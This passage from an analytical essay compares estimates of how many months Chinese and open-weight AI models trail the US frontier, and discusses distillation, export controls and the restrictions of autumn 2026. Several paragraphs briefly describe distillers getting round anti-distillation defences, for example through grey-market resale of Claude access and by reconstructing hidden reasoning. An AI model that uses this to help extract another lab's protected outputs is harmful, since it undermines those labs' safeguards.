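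The two scenarios change everything at once, so a policymaker can't use them to tell whether chips or model access makes the difference. Anthropic expects chips and model access to interact, because a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively.

A lead of one or two years would also require copying to slow substantially. In the worked example, halving the copying rate δ doubled the lag from six months to twelve, so a 24-month lead would require cutting δ by three-quarters. δ might not need to fall that far, because export controls would also slow the follower's own research. But anyone who uses a model can see most of its capabilities, and a follower with few chips can still learn from them which methods are worth trying.

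## How far behind followers have been

If AI speeds up copying as much as frontier research, followers should trail by fewer months now than before the leaders automated much of their work. A constant lag while the frontier accelerates would mean that copying has not kept up and the capability gap is growing. Several organisations have tracked the lag, so we can at least try this test.

Estimates of the lag differ, though. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported two in June. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, had put the American lead over China at six to nine months, while Stanford University's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it.

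### Ways of measuring the lag

The longest records of this lag come from Epoch AI and use its Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day it came out, and the lag grew by a day for every day without a better open model.

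Epoch AI calculates this figure for every day in a period and averages the results. Because the scores are uncertain, it counts an open model as level with an older leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. This rule favors the follower. If Epoch AI instead requires the open model to have the higher score outright, the average for early 2026 rises from four months to six.

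In a separate comparison of Chinese and American models, Epoch AI treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest lag it found was 14 months, for GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

Governments run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compares the cyber skills of open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It uses 70 short tasks, which each model may attempt five times, and simulated company networks that a model must break into by itself. One of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. The two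 bodies then tested Kimi K3 together for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The press has reported several other estimates. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, which fitted trend lines to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on the LiveBench test. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the longest of the recent estimates.

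| Source | What it compares | Period | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the frontier, on Epoch's index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | The same | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, on Epoch's index | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
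| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | The same | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and the American frontier, on Epoch's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 and leading American models on cyber tasks | July 2026 | 17 steps of 32 against 28.5; no lag in months |
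| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models on METR's task lengths | To 1 September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Straits Times | Chinese and American scores on LiveBench | October 2026 | 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese models and the frontier | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

### Why the figures disagree

Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag depend heavily on the choice of test. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek itself put the model about three to six months behind. UK AISI found it level with a five-month-old Claude model on short cyber tasks, but behind a seven-month-old one on The Last Ones. CAISI put the lag at eight months.

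CAISI's tests included a private set of abstract puzzles and a software benchmark that CAISI had built itself, neither of which DeepSeek could have trained on. Developers often tune their models to the public benchmarks that buyers use to compare them, and Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. That would make most of the lags in the table underestimates.

Kimi K3's results had a similar spread. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. scaling01 points out that the 35 included no cyber tests, no tests with very long documents and no serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, which Epoch AI ran, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old.

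The estimated lag also depends on which benchmarks an index includes and how it weights them. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular weighted average of benchmarks, scaling01 put K3 about 1.5 months behind, or 2.9 months by trend line. On Epoch's index, the gaps were 5.3 and 6.1 months. Short coding problems and agent tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis weighting, while Epoch's index accounts for each benchmark's difficulty and how well it separates strong models. A follower that concentrates on coding will therefore look closer on the Artificial Analysis index than on Epoch's. A lab that mainly wants help with its own software might reasonably care more about the Artificial Analysis index.

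Changes to an index can also affect the measured gap. In July, K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. By mid-September, Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version with different tests, on which K3 scored 44 and the newer Fable 5.1 scored 53. In November, after another change of method, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Fable 5.2 scored 65. The gap grew from three points to 18 in four months, but nobody can tell how much of that is progress by the leader without rescoring all these models on one version.

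Scores on Epoch AI's index have also shifted. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap between open models and the frontier at about seven points, which it compared to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In its 2026 table, those two models are less than three points apart. The increase in the average gap from seven points to eight therefore looks small but may be large.

Most series measure the lag from models' public release dates. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Ignoring these delays wouldn't affect the trend if they stayed constant. But if leaders held models back for longer in 2026 than in 2024, the lag between release dates would shrink even if followers hadn't caught up at all.

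Bloomberg Intelligence's figure measures a difference in scores, not a lag in time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of about 3%. On a test with a maximum score, leaders have less room to improve as they near the top, so the difference can shrink even while the leader is pulling further ahead on harder problems. Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the report, cautioned that such rankings shift. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

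### Whether the lag has shrunk

The capability gap and the lag can be compared over time within a single edition of Epoch AI's index. The first four models in the table come from Epoch's 2026 data, and the score for Kimi K3 is a preliminary one from scaling01. Each lag starts at the release of an American model that had already scored higher.

| Open-weight model | Release | Score | Leading American model at the time | Gap (points) | Lag (months) |
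| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | Grok 4: 147.4 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro: 153.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro: 154.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 157.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 155.5 | Claude Fable 5: 160 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

If the comparison has missed a strong American model, the true gaps and lags are larger than these. The figures also describe each follower just after it releases a new model, when it is closest to the frontier. July 2025 was an unusually good moment for the followers, since two months earlier DeepSeek's updated R1 had been 5.1 points behind o3. From December onwards the lag fell from 7.5 months to a little over five and then stopped falling, but the table has too few models to distinguish this from no trend.

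Applying the rule also requires knowing how much the frontier has accelerated. Epoch AI finds that its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and estimates a 90% acceleration. If copying and the followers' own research had sped up by the same factor, a seven-month lag would have shrunk to between three and four months. Most of the later lags on this index are five months or more, and CAISI's is eight months, so by this measure copying has not kept pace with the frontier.

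But we can learn little from that result about AI doing research. The acceleration of 2024 coincided with the switch to reasoning models and came well before agents did much of the leaders' work. Since then the frontier on Epoch's index has risen in a straight line, with no second acceleration to test the followers against. If AI had changed nothing, we would expect a steady lag behind a frontier that moves at a steady pace.

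The UK cyber series fits the opposite reading best. The institute used the same kind of test throughout, and the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. If followers' own research stayed in proportion to the leaders', the midpoints of those ranges imply that the copying rate rose by about 45%. But the institute also saw frontier cyber skills advance rapidly up to February 2026, and a burst like that temporarily shortens the lag by itself.

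The next burst visibly affected the capability gap. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that UK AISI had seen. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 tasks, while the American models did so in about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results reflect what the models can do rather than what customers get.

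In an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took the result to mean a lag of about six months in cyber. That is within the range UK AISI had reported earlier in the month, so the jump in scores at the frontier does not show up as a longer lag.

Mozilla's figures suggest that followers are speeding up. By its calculation, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year. Copying alone can't put followers ahead, so either their own research has become faster than the leaders' or the trend reflects a temporary spurt. scaling01 found the same pattern on the Artificial Analysis index, where the trend lines cross in late 2027. On Epoch's index they never cross. Mozilla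 campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

Even a perfect series of lag measurements would not yet show whether copying has sped up as much as frontier research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Suppose the whole frontier doubled its pace that month, when the follower in the earlier example was six months behind. If copying and the follower's own research also doubled in speed, the lag would fall to three months by July 2026. If only research sped up, the lag would be about 4.8 months. Published lags for that July range from under two months to about six, a wider spread than the 1.8-month difference between the two cases. By the end of 2027 the lags would be 3.0 and 5.8 months, so the two cases would be easier to tell apart.

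### American followers and the turnover at the top

Most of these series track Chinese or open-weight models rather than second-tier American labs, which don't face export controls. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, about twelve weeks after o3's release. GPT-5 passed both a month later. Epoch AI's rough guess is that xAI used nearly eight times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4's score five months after Grok 4's release, using less than a hundredth as much computing.

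Meta fell much further behind and then recovered. Its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 132.7 in Epoch AI's data, 11 points below Google's best model. OpenAI had released a better model than Maverick almost seven months earlier. A year later Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1, within three points of the leader and about two months behind. No Chinese lab in these series cut its lag that quickly. Meta had the chips and money to do its own research on a large scale, and the scores don't show how much it also learned from others. Its recovery is therefore better evidence that a rich follower can catch up than that copying has become easier.

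Several companies have taken turns in the lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes at the top of Epoch's index since February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4. The median model led for about seven weeks, and o1, which lasted longest after GPT-4, led for a little over three months. Some of these changes were between models from the same company. GPT-5.4 Pro led from 5 March 2026 until OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 Pro overtook it seven weeks later.

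Still, the lead has often passed between companies. Google held it in November 2025 and again in February 2026. No company has yet turned a few weeks in the lead into a lasting advantage, at least on public models. This is only weak evidence that leads don't compound, because the leading companies didn't begin handing much of their research to agents until 2026.

Labs also follow one another in smaller models, where Chinese labs have usually led in open weights. In November, Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, matched Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B on the Artificial Analysis index, several months after the Qwen model's release.

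### How far behind they would be without copying

The lag record doesn't show how followers would have done on their own, but there are two estimates. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, bases its estimate on leading American labs having about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. The institute then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments distilling R1 into smaller models to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

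The remaining 6.5 months is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured. This is reassuring, but the figures would match less well if followers also benefited from other things, such as hiring, reading papers or using compute more efficiently. The R1 students were also far smaller than a frontier model, and the benefit of distillation varied widely with the student's size and the test.

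Converting compute into months also requires an assumption. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, then a year of frontier progress is worth about 13 times the compute. Part of a year's progress comes from better methods, so the calculation seems to assume that Chinese labs can improve their methods as quickly as American labs do, without learning from them. If they couldn't, they would fall further behind every month, and 13 months would be too short.

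ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. It got this figure by adding the estimated time saved by copying to the observed lag of six to seven months. Because it took the 6.5-month lag from the Institute for Progress, its estimate isn't an independent check. ChinaTalk also suggests adding two months to account for models that American labs keep internal, which would make the lag about nine months now and 15 or 16 without copying.

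ChinaTalk thinks 6.5 months is probably too low, because distillation is only one of the ways followers benefit from being behind. Leading labs pay high prices for new training data and practice environments for reinforcement learning, for example, and suppliers often sell the same material to others months later for much less. A lab that waits can spend the savings on something else. Followers also learn from rumours, published papers and stolen secrets.

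Others would put the loss lower. Lambert judged in Interconnects that the distillation campaigns Anthropic had disclosed had a very mixed impact. Beren points out in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that a lab that lost access to a leader's model could turn to human experts. It would then lose less than the full value of the data it had been collecting. In that case, the estimate of 6.5 months would better describe how much distillation helps followers today than how much losing it would hurt them.

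### The restrictions of autumn 2026

Two sources of help for Chinese labs became harder to use in the autumn of 2026. The US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on data centres in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. American labs also strengthened their defences against distillation. Anthropic claimed to have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI said that its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning had fallen from 54% to under 1%. If followers depend heavily on either source, their lag should now grow.

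Some early signs fit this. In November, Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, a Bloomberg report on unused computing capacity in the region, and a report in The Information that DeepSeek was having trouble with the hidden reasoning. By then, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

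Tom's Hardware presents nine months as what the gap would become if the distillation defences held Chinese labs back further, not as a measurement. The same article cites an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, about the long-run average for Chinese models.

The lag also could not have grown that fast. A follower that made no progress at all would fall one more month behind each month, so Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months at the start of September could have reached at most 7.4 by the end of November on the same measure. The restrictions should have a much smaller effect at first. In the worked example, halving the copying rate lengthens a six-month lag by only about 0.8 months after three months. Most of the jump from 4.4 to nine months must come from comparing different measures.

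It is also too early to see much of the new defences' effect. Labs presumably trained many of the models they released in October and November on data they had collected before the defences began. A chip shortage can delay a release within weeks, as it reportedly did at Zhipu, but a shortage of good training data would show up only in the next generation of models.

The two restrictions arrived together, so we couldn't tell which one had caused a longer lag. Around the same time, the leaders also released strong new models, Artificial Analysis revised its index, and DeepSeek was moving its software to Huawei's chips, which could slow the company for a while regardless of what happened to distillation.

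The restrictions may also have been weaker in practice. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers who offer Claude through overseas servers, some of whom also sell customers' requests and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically. Even the earlier campaigns are disputed. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand and on data it had taken from American labs, but Mozilla's report calls the claim that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 "asserted, and unshown".

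Comparing individual labs in 2027 could be more informative than the national average. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, so the distillation defences should affect it more than the rental limits. ByteDance reportedly trains in South-East Asian data centres and its founder says it won't distil, so the rental limits should affect it more. If DeepSeek's lag grew and ByteDance's didn't, that would suggest that access to the leaders' models had helped more than rented chips. The two companies differ in many other ways, so even a clear result would need supporting evidence from other labs.
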